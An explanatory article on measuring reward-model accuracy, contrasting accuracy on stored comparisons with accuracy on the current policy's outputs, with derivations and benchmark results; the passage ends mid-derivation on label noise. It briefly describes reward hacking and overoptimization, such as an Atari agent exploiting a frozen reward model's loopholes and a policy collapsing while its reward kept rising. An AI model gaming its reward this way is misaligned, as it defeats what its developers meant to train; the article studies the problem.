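# Measuring reward-model accuracy: logged comparisons versus the current policy's outputs

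## How reward models are trained and scored on stored comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although AI systems as well as people may provide the judgments used to train the reward model.

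Developers usually report a reward model's quality as its accuracy, which is the share of comparisons between two responses in which the model scores the judge's preferred response higher. They compute this share on stored comparisons held back from training. But the language model changes during its own training, and its later responses may be quite unlike the stored ones. The reported accuracy can then be a poor guide to the reliability of the scores used to train the language model.

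### The training pipeline

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed that a reward model learn what to achieve from a user's feedback while an agent learns how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. Both processes run at the same time, with the user in the loop. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked in batches instead. They sent labellers a large set of comparisons, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and repeated. This process produces a store of logged comparisons, each recording a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one.

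*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the InstructGPT project, which followed the usual order of steps. Labellers first wrote example answers, and a pretrained language model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting policy. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

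Next, labellers ranked between four and nine sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. To build the reward model, the team removed the fine-tuned language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, and trained the network to output one number. They put all the pairs from a prompt in one training example, because a single pass over shuffled pairs made the model overfit.

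In the last step, the policy wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored them. This step uses no human labels, so if the reward model is wrong about a kind of response the policy has begun to write, the error goes uncorrected until somebody collects new comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A comparison yields a winner and no numbers. To get from winners to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

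$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the probabilities of the two possible verdicts add up to one.

Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. The reward model's margin on the pair is $m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average of

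$$-\log \sigma(m) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 3.05 at a margin of −3, which is a confident mistake. As the margin increases, both the loss and its gradient approach zero. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive, while the loss also depends on its size, so two reward models with equal accuracy can have very different losses.

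Comparisons identify only score differences within a prompt, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no margin. The amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey for statisticians. With a linear scoring layer, the fit is a logistic regression on differences between the features of two responses. The zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. We can't tell which answer is better from a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another, so accuracy always concerns two responses to the same prompt.

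### Optimizing a policy against the scores

The reinforcement-learning step looks for a policy with high scores that stays close to the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the current policy writes, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. At 5 nats, a response from the current policy is typically about 150 times as probable under that policy as under the starting one.

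Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it stops the policy from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data. In giving the second reason, they assumed that the scores are trustworthy only for outputs similar to the logged responses.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this step. It samples responses from the current policy, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits how far each update can move the policy.

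Best-of-N sampling needs no training. It draws $N$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ gives the KL divergence of the resulting policy, which is 1.2 nats for $N=8$ and 5.2 for $N=512$. The final PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues had much higher KL divergences, at 14 and 18 nats. Reinforcement learning generally requires more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so KL divergence is more useful for comparing policies produced by the same method than policies produced by different methods.

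A third method, DPO, needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The policy that maximizes the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels and the loss can train the policy directly on comparisons. A DPO policy therefore defines an implied reward model, and one can compute its accuracy too.

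### One reward model, two accuracies

Accuracy has no value until somebody specifies the comparisons. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a distribution over labelled comparisons $(x, y_w, y_l)$. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{D}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. On a finite test set the expectation becomes a simple average, in which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a success.

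Two choices of $\mathcal{D}$ matter here. Call the model, or mix of models, that wrote the stored responses the logging policy, $\mu$. The same reward model $r$ then has

$$\text{offline accuracy:}\quad \mathrm{Acc}_{\log}(r), \qquad x\sim\rho_{\log},\;\; (y,y')\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x),$$

$$\text{on-policy accuracy:}\quad \mathrm{Acc}_{\pi}(r), \qquad x\sim\rho,\;\; y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x) \text{ independently},$$

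with a judge's label deciding in each case which response is $y_w$. Once the reward model and the log are fixed, offline accuracy is a single number. On-policy accuracy changes whenever $\pi$ does, and estimating it takes new labels. The prompts may differ as well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the training prompts and to outputs of the current policy, so that a benchmark built from other prompts and other models' outputs may mislead.

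Offline and on-policy accuracy can differ even if the reward model's accuracy on each type of pair stays the same. For example, a model might rank 85% of pairs correctly when one response is plainly better and 60% when the two are close. If the log has four plain pairs for every close one, offline accuracy is 80%. If 90% of pairs from the current policy are close, on-policy accuracy is 62.5%. A larger test set from the log would not reveal this gap, because it only makes the estimate more precise for the distribution the logged pairs came from. With 2,000 independent pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is already about one percentage point.

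Human judges also have difficulty with close pairs. Researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two varied samples from a single reinforcement-learning policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even the true reward function matches a noisy label with probability only $\sigma(|m|)$ on a pair whose true margin is $m$. The highest attainable accuracy therefore also depends on $\mathcal{D}$, and lower accuracy on current outputs doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is worse. Razin and colleagues avoid the problem of noisy labels by defining a correct ranking as one that agrees with the true reward, which no developer can observe.

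InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This is a good result for how well the reward models generalize to new labellers, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be on responses from a policy that has since changed.

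### Who writes the logged responses

In the textbook version of RLHF, the fine-tuned starting model writes both responses in each comparison. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes this setup. The logged responses match the policy's outputs only until the first update changes the policy. After that, the logged comparisons are off-policy pairs, meaning that the policy now in training did not write their responses.

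Actual logs mix comparisons from several sources. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from supervised policies and some from PPO policies. Stiennon and colleagues published a breakdown of theirs and conceded that they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample. They trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons. About half paired a human-written summary with one from a supervised model, and the other half paired two summaries from that same model. By the fourth generation, the log also included best-of-N samples and PPO outputs, with more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from the same PPO policy. However, those PPO policies had been trained against the third-generation reward model. The policy trained against the fourth-generation model did not yet exist, so that model's training data could not include its outputs.

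Developers who use public datasets start with comparisons that are further from their current policy's outputs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, trains and tests reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, with test splits of 915 to 2,332 pairs. In PRISM, another public collection, one comparison concerns the name of the South African president. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that office-holders change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model can rank this pair correctly and still be unable to tell which of two fluent, correct answers from the same modern chatbot is better.

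A log's age is separate from its authorship. A log written by the starting policy becomes outdated as training changes the policy. The distance between the starting policy and the current one begins at zero, and the developer can track it in nats and compute each stored response's probability under both policies. If an unrelated model wrote the log, the distance may be large before the first update, and if the writer was a person or a closed commercial model, the developer may be unable to compute both probabilities. Such a log is off-policy even if it was collected recently. Labels can also become outdated if judges gradually change their standards. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by repeating one type of comparison in most batches, and found that the preference rate stayed roughly constant.

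Tracking on-policy accuracy with human labelers would mean paying for new labels at every checkpoint, so many experiments use a reward model in their place. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs. They held out a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

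The gold model can easily label any pair from any policy, so both accuracies can be computed throughout training. However, the design loses some realism. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels lack the disagreement found among people. The design also would not reveal a flaw shared by the gold model and its proxies.

Even when labels are cheap, researchers disagree over which distribution, if any, a reported accuracy should refer to. Some defend a fixed test set, others call for fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs, and others reweight old comparisons to approximate fresh ones. A fourth group would replace accuracy with another quantity.

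## The case for fixed test sets

Many research groups publish reward models before the future users have started training, so there is no current policy on which to measure accuracy. A fixed test set gives each group a figure that readers can compare with other groups' figures. On-policy accuracy figures are not directly comparable. If one laboratory measures 70% on its own policy and another measures 75% on a different one, we can't tell which reward model is better.

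Testing two reward models on the same pairs also makes the comparison more precise, because pairs on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out. If exactly one of the two is right on a share $d$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$. For 2,000 pairs and $d = 0.1$, that is 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points for two separate samples of 2,000 pairs at accuracies near 70%. A laboratory can get the same benefit by running several reward models on one batch of fresh pairs. Other laboratories benefit only if the first one publishes the batch, which then becomes a fixed test set.

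Fixed sets are also quick to use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its benchmark takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. The alternative is to let the reward model guide a policy and then judge what the policy writes. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this usually needs outside judgments, and that developers must collect them again whenever the reward model or the language model changes. The makers of a fixed set label it only once, so they can check each label more carefully. They can also choose questions with a checkable answer, which avoids much of the disagreement that arises when people compare two similar samples from one policy.

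### Who wrote the responses and who checked the labels

Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench* in March 2024. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Many of the labels have a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a factual error. The score is pairwise accuracy, according to Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, so guessing scores 50%. Much of the material, including older models' responses, came from earlier chatbot tests. The team checked labels by hand and added adversarial examples, correct and buggy code, and requests that a model should or should not refuse.

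In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) objected to test pairs made by deliberately spoiling a good response to produce the rejected one. A policy in training makes its own kinds of mistakes, which may be harder to spot. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Twenty leading models wrote the responses, and 6,120 people voted.

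For PPE's second part, four models answered questions from five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each model answered each question 32 times, and the tests' own programs marked the answers right or wrong. The team discarded most questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, and kept 2,555 prompts. Every comparison in this part is between two answers from the same model, which is closer to what a reward model scores during policy training.

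PPE's simplest score on the human votes is accuracy, excluding ties. On the checked answers, PPE reports accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and plots how often the reward model's top choice among $K$ samples is correct, for $K$ from 1 to 32. If this curve falls as $K$ increases, the reward model is giving its highest scores to wrong answers that appear only in larger samples.

Human votes and correctness labels can favour different reward models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers longer answers. On hard prompts it agrees with 59.8% of the human votes, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a trained reward model, at 59.3%. On pairs of right and wrong answers it scores 46%, which is below chance and lower than every other model in the table. Fresh votes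 on a policy's outputs could have the same bias towards length, which is a good argument for verifiable labels.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 because the original had become too easy to distinguish between strong reward models. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on the new set. The new set has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users, which are less likely to have appeared in reward models' training data. Twenty language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some human writers wrote the responses.

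The checking differs between the benchmark's six domains. For 475 factual questions, GPT-4o judged the responses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. For 183 mathematical questions, the researchers used a majority vote among sampled answers to propose the correct one, then checked every item by hand. Another 160 prompts include an exact instruction, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program tests whether each response follows it. All four responses to such a prompt come from one model, so that differences in general quality do not reveal the correct response. The remaining domains cover safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers.

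In five of the six domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score is the plain average of the six domains. In the published table, the best reward model averages 84.1 but scores 66.3 on exact instructions.

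The objection to spoiled responses still partly applies to RewardBench 2, because more than half of its factual items include errors that a model was told to make. Malik and colleagues compared ways of building this domain and found that reward models scored lowest when all the wrong responses contained natural errors. They kept both kinds of error because natural errors alone yielded too few items.

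Zhou and colleagues chose breadth over verification in their benchmark, RMB, which has more than 18,000 pairs in 49 everyday situations, with responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 rated the responses, and its preferences matched those of human annotators on 75% to 78% of a sample. RMB also has lists in which the reward model must rank a winning response above every loser. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges helpfulness, it gets 84% of the pairs right but only 71% of the lists.

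### Best-of-N, the favourable case

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks answers. On seven standard tests, they sampled 16 candidate answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned model that has not had preference training. For each of 113 reward models, they took the candidate it scored highest and graded it as if it were Tulu's only answer. The reward models' average grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

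The same experiments show that RewardBench had saturated. Five of the reward models that the team trained scored between 87.1 and 89.3 on RewardBench, but their best-of-16 averages ranged from 49.2 to 56.4. On RewardBench 2, the five scored between 65.8 and 72.6, in the same order as their best-of-16 averages.

Best-of-N is the easier case for a fixed set because it stays close to the starting policy. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, by the formula given earlier, and can't make any response more than 16 times as probable as it was under the starting policy. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates a type of response that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 samples is of this type is at most 16 in 10,000, so the flaw can affect at most that share of final answers, and a test set that misses it will still be a good guide to the reward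 model's accuracy.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the odd responses score well, an update makes them more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and this repeats until the KL penalty outweighs the gain in score. A rare flaw can come to dominate the policy's output. In best-of-N, the model that writes the candidates never changes, so a developer who has settled on one generator can collect and label its samples once, and the log stays current as long as they use that generator.

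Frick and colleagues argue that taking 32 samples per prompt produces a KL divergence very similar to PPO's. But the formula gives 2.5 nats for best-of-32, while the final PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues were at 14 and 18 nats. PPE's curves are probably a fair test of light optimization but a weaker test of long training runs.

The 0.87 also depends on a fairly weak generator. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of the models' 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made little difference. Using a weaker generator was reasonable, since the test requires some wrong answers. But it is unclear how well the benchmark predicts results for a strong policy whose candidates are nearly all acceptable.

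Older benchmark scores predicted even best-of-N results less reliably. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, averaged 58.3 in best-of-16, while one that scored 73.6 on RewardBench averaged 61.1. Zhou and colleagues also report that RMB tracks best-of-N results more closely than RewardBench does.

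### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Frick and colleagues asked people to judge policies after training. They picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The team used these scores to build nine preference datasets, pairing the top response with one of randomly chosen rank. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each dataset with DPO and put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes.

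The nine policies' resulting ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained Llama model. Four policies scored slightly below that model, though by less than the margin of error. Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best single predictor of these ratings, and the team reports a correlation of 77% between its evaluations and the outcome. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

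Nine policies are a small sample for such claims. With nine points, a conventional 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many metrics and categories against the same nine outcomes, and the best of many candidates usually looks better than it would on new data. The negative result for RewardBench is weaker still because the researchers had selected the reward models for high RewardBench scores. Small differences among top models may be mostly noise, even if the benchmark separates good models from bad ones. The result does show that picking the top scorer on a nearly saturated benchmark is a poor way to choose a reward model.

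This was also a mild test of drift, because the reward models scored only responses from the starting model, not from the trained policies. DPO then trained on those stored scores. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO, which scores new outputs throughout training, may require different qualities in a reward model.

The benchmarks predict policy performance less well with PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained policies with four reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policies all averaged between 61.6 and 62.8 on a broad set of tests. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Malik and colleagues did the same with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on nine tests before PPO.

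| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the policy's lineage and matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones, same lineage | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two with the policy's lineage but other training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

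A very low benchmark score did predict a bad result. Above about 50, the score had no visible relationship to the result among the matched models. Across those nine, the correlation between the benchmark and the PPO average is about −0.26, indistinguishable from zero with so few points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

One of the Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark score of all 17, at 72.6, and the best result in best-of-16. But after PPO its policy averaged 54.5, barely above the starting point, and lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. The Llama-based models also ranked at or near the top on other fixed test sets (RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE), so the problem isn't limited to RewardBench 2.

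Malik and colleagues call a reward model "off-policy" if it started from a different base model than the policy, or if its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. They don't mean that the logged responses were old or that another model wrote them. The different base models can be closely related. For example, Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model.

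Stale data can't explain the main result. Two of the three Llama-based reward models were trained on the same mixture of comparisons as three of the matched ones, so only the base model differed. That mixture included responses from the policy's starting model. The two reward models with other training prompts are harder to interpret because they were trained only on a separate collection, the Skywork preference mix, so their prompts, responses and labels all differed. Unfamiliar responses may have contributed to their lower averages, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from those of the prompts and labels.

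The study also leaves open whether the reward models became less accurate as the policies changed. The team did not measure their accuracy on the PPO policies' own outputs, and it reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, which would hide a later decline. The experiment shows that a good result depends on the combination of reward model and policy, whereas a benchmark score describes only the reward model. Malik and colleagues recommend taking the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the same lineage as the policy, so a fixed test set can still help a developer choose the recipe.

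In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The two had nearly equal accuracy. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise form of RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes. The researchers then used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, although the reward kept rising in both runs.

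Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference explanation. On the PPE pairs that RRM-32B judged correctly, 62% of its explanations missed the real reason, against 37% for Qwen3-14B. Two models are too few to establish the cause, but the method gives supporters of fixed sets an argument. Lai and colleagues kept the stored responses, checked the reward model's explanations as well as its verdicts, and found a difference that accuracy scores didn't show.

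### Fixed sets in 2026

Researchers still rely on these benchmarks. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) evaluates reward models on eight public suites, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RMB, with 35,184 test items in total. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RewardBench 2, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose 620 response pairs come from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), which proposes updating the reward model with scores from the current policy's responses, evaluates the updated model on six benchmarks.

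Developers of newer test sets increasingly check them against trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by the results of best-of-16 and PPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and compares this ranking with the one from its stored pairs. Such checks sometimes find weak agreement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained policies with 13 reward models and found correlations below 0.4, even for versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each error is.

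Another remedy is to renew the test set. Frick and colleagues note that they can collect new Chatbot Arena votes at any time, and that anyone can extend the second part of PPE to other tests with checkable answers. New votes would bring in newer models and reduce the risk that reward models have already trained on the test. But scores on the new edition would not be comparable with scores on the old one, and the responses would still come from popular chatbots instead of the policy a developer is training.

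*RLAnything* (2026) comes closer to sampling from the policy under test. In its evaluation on computer-use tasks, a policy makes 16 attempts at each task, and the reward model judges the final outcome and the individual steps. A program verifies the outcomes, and a stronger model labels the steps by majority vote. This procedure is part of one research project, not a public leaderboard. A team with a different policy would have to generate and label its own attempts.

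## The case for testing on the current policy's outputs

Each policy update depends only on the scores of responses the policy has generated, so the reward model's errors on other responses can't affect the update. Supporters of fresh comparisons therefore argue that developers should measure accuracy on pairs of responses sampled from the current policy.

The mathematics of the update supports them. Let $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the direction in which the policy's parameters $\theta$ must move to make response $y$ more likely. For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of $r(x,y)\,s(y)$ over the policy's own samples. Since $s(y)$ averages to zero over those samples, the gradient also equals

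$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)\Big].$$

On-policy accuracy is defined on these same pairs. On each pair, the sign of the score difference determines which response the update favours, so a wrongly ranked pair pushes the policy towards the worse response. The size of the difference also affects the update, but accuracy doesn't measure it. The KL penalty adds a separate term that doesn't depend on the reward model.

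### Why a reward model depends on who wrote its data

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that machine-learning models usually make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on, but a learning agent keeps producing new inputs. In an Atari experiment they cited, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score rose while the real game score plummeted. Nobody was giving further feedback, so the loopholes the agent found went uncorrected. Leike and colleagues recommended collecting feedback while the agent trains.

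They also wanted reward models to be accurate "off-policy", meaning in situations the agent has never reached. Such a model could steer an agent away from a harmful action before the agent ever tried it. Measuring on-policy accuracy can't test for this, because it covers only what the policy already does.

More data from the same log does not always help. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward model can depend on which policy wrote the compared responses, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores correctly predict how often each response beats a random response from the logging policy, but they may mispredict how often one particular response beats another. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences exactly, the scores fit every pair and the logging policy makes no difference. Otherwise,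 the scores can change with the logging policy because they are fitted to win rates against its responses.

In one of their examples, three people each rank three responses consistently. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can fit all three majorities. Suppose almost every logged response is C. Since B beats C two times in three, its fitted score is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ above C's. A beats C one time in three, so its score is 0.69 below C's. The reward model therefore predicts that 80% of people prefer B to A, although two thirds prefer A. This mistake hardly affects offline accuracy, because the log contains almost no pairs of A and B, but it becomes important if the policy starts producing both.

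Munos and colleagues conclude that developers must completely retrain the reward model after each round of data collection. They propose a preference model that takes both responses as input together. In the ideal case, this model does not depend on the logging policy. The theorem does not show how large the effect is for real preferences.

### What makes the two figures differ

Offline accuracy usually overstates how well the reward model judges the current policy's outputs when the policy has learned to write a new kind of response. The reward model has had little training on such responses, and the stored test pairs contain few of them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes one form of this problem, in which a reward model trained on the initial model's mostly low-reward outputs can become miscalibrated when a better policy earns higher rewards. New habits can also be superficial, such as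 using more emoji. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model for social chat, in which emoji use rose sharply around the eleventh and twelfth versions.

Offline accuracy is also too high if the current policy's responses are closer in quality than the stored ones. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, annotators marked how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of the pairs where one response was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Meta had taken the two responses from different model variants and varied the sampling temperature to make the data more diverse. Two samples from a single policy are likely to be more alike.

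Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. They gave three possible reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Adding more good responses to the training data would help with the second problem but perhaps not the others. Misranking two nearly equal responses does little harm, so a drop in accuracy from such mistakes is less worrying than an equal drop caused by a new kind of response.

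A change in prompts can raise or lower the measured accuracy. About half of the 86,000 comparisons in Anthropic's first dataset came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, while a later dataset from newer policies had none. If adversarial requests are harder to judge, offline accuracy on the first dataset would understate accuracy on ordinary requests. In a conversation, the prompt includes the policy's earlier replies, so it changes as the policy does. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier models' conversations. In a test on users, the copy trained on the newer prompts did 10.6% better on depth of engagement. This suggests that old prompts are a poor substitute for current ones, although the result concerns policy training rather than reward-model accuracy.

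When the labellers or guidelines change, offline accuracy is usually too high by the new standard, because the reward model was trained on the old one. If the new labellers are better, it can instead be too low. Bai and colleagues warned that their pool of crowdworkers had changed during the project and that its quality had probably improved.

People label close pairs less consistently, which lowers the accuracy measured on fresh pairs even if the reward model ranks them as well as before. The effect reverses if the log has one hasty label per pair and the fresh batch has three careful ones. Offline accuracy can also be too low if the makers of a test set deliberately chose hard pairs, or if the policy no longer writes a kind of response that the reward model misjudges.

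### A worked example

Suppose that a reward model meets three kinds of pair, in these invented proportions.

| Kind of pair | Reward model's accuracy | Share of the log | Share of current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 15% |
| Close in quality | 65% | 25% | 55% |
| In a new style | 40% | 5% | 30% |

The reward model's accuracy on the log is $0.70\times90 + 0.25\times65 + 0.05\times40$, or about 81%. The same reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs is $0.15\times90 + 0.55\times65 + 0.30\times40$, or about 61%.

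Close pairs account for 7.5 points of the 20-point gap, because their share rises by 30 percentage points and the reward model is 25 points less accurate on them than on easy pairs. The new style accounts for the other 12.5 points. The new style is the more urgent problem because the reward model's accuracy on it is 40%, which means it scores the worse response higher more than half the time. Adding new-style comparisons to the training data may fix this.

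The problem is hard to detect in the log because a test set of 2,000 stored pairs would contain only about 100 in the new style. If measured accuracy on those pairs were 40%, the 95% interval would run from roughly 30% to 50%. Someone who knew the three accuracies and the current shares could calculate the 61% without new labels, which is the idea behind reweighting old data.

The offline figure can also be too low. If the current outputs were 90% easy pairs and 10% close ones, on-policy accuracy would be 87.5%, which is higher than the offline figure.

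### Separating label noise from real decline

A fall in measured accuracy may come entirely from the labels. Let $a$ be the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and $q$ the share that a labeller labels correctly, and assume that their mistakes are independent. The reward model agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is

$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

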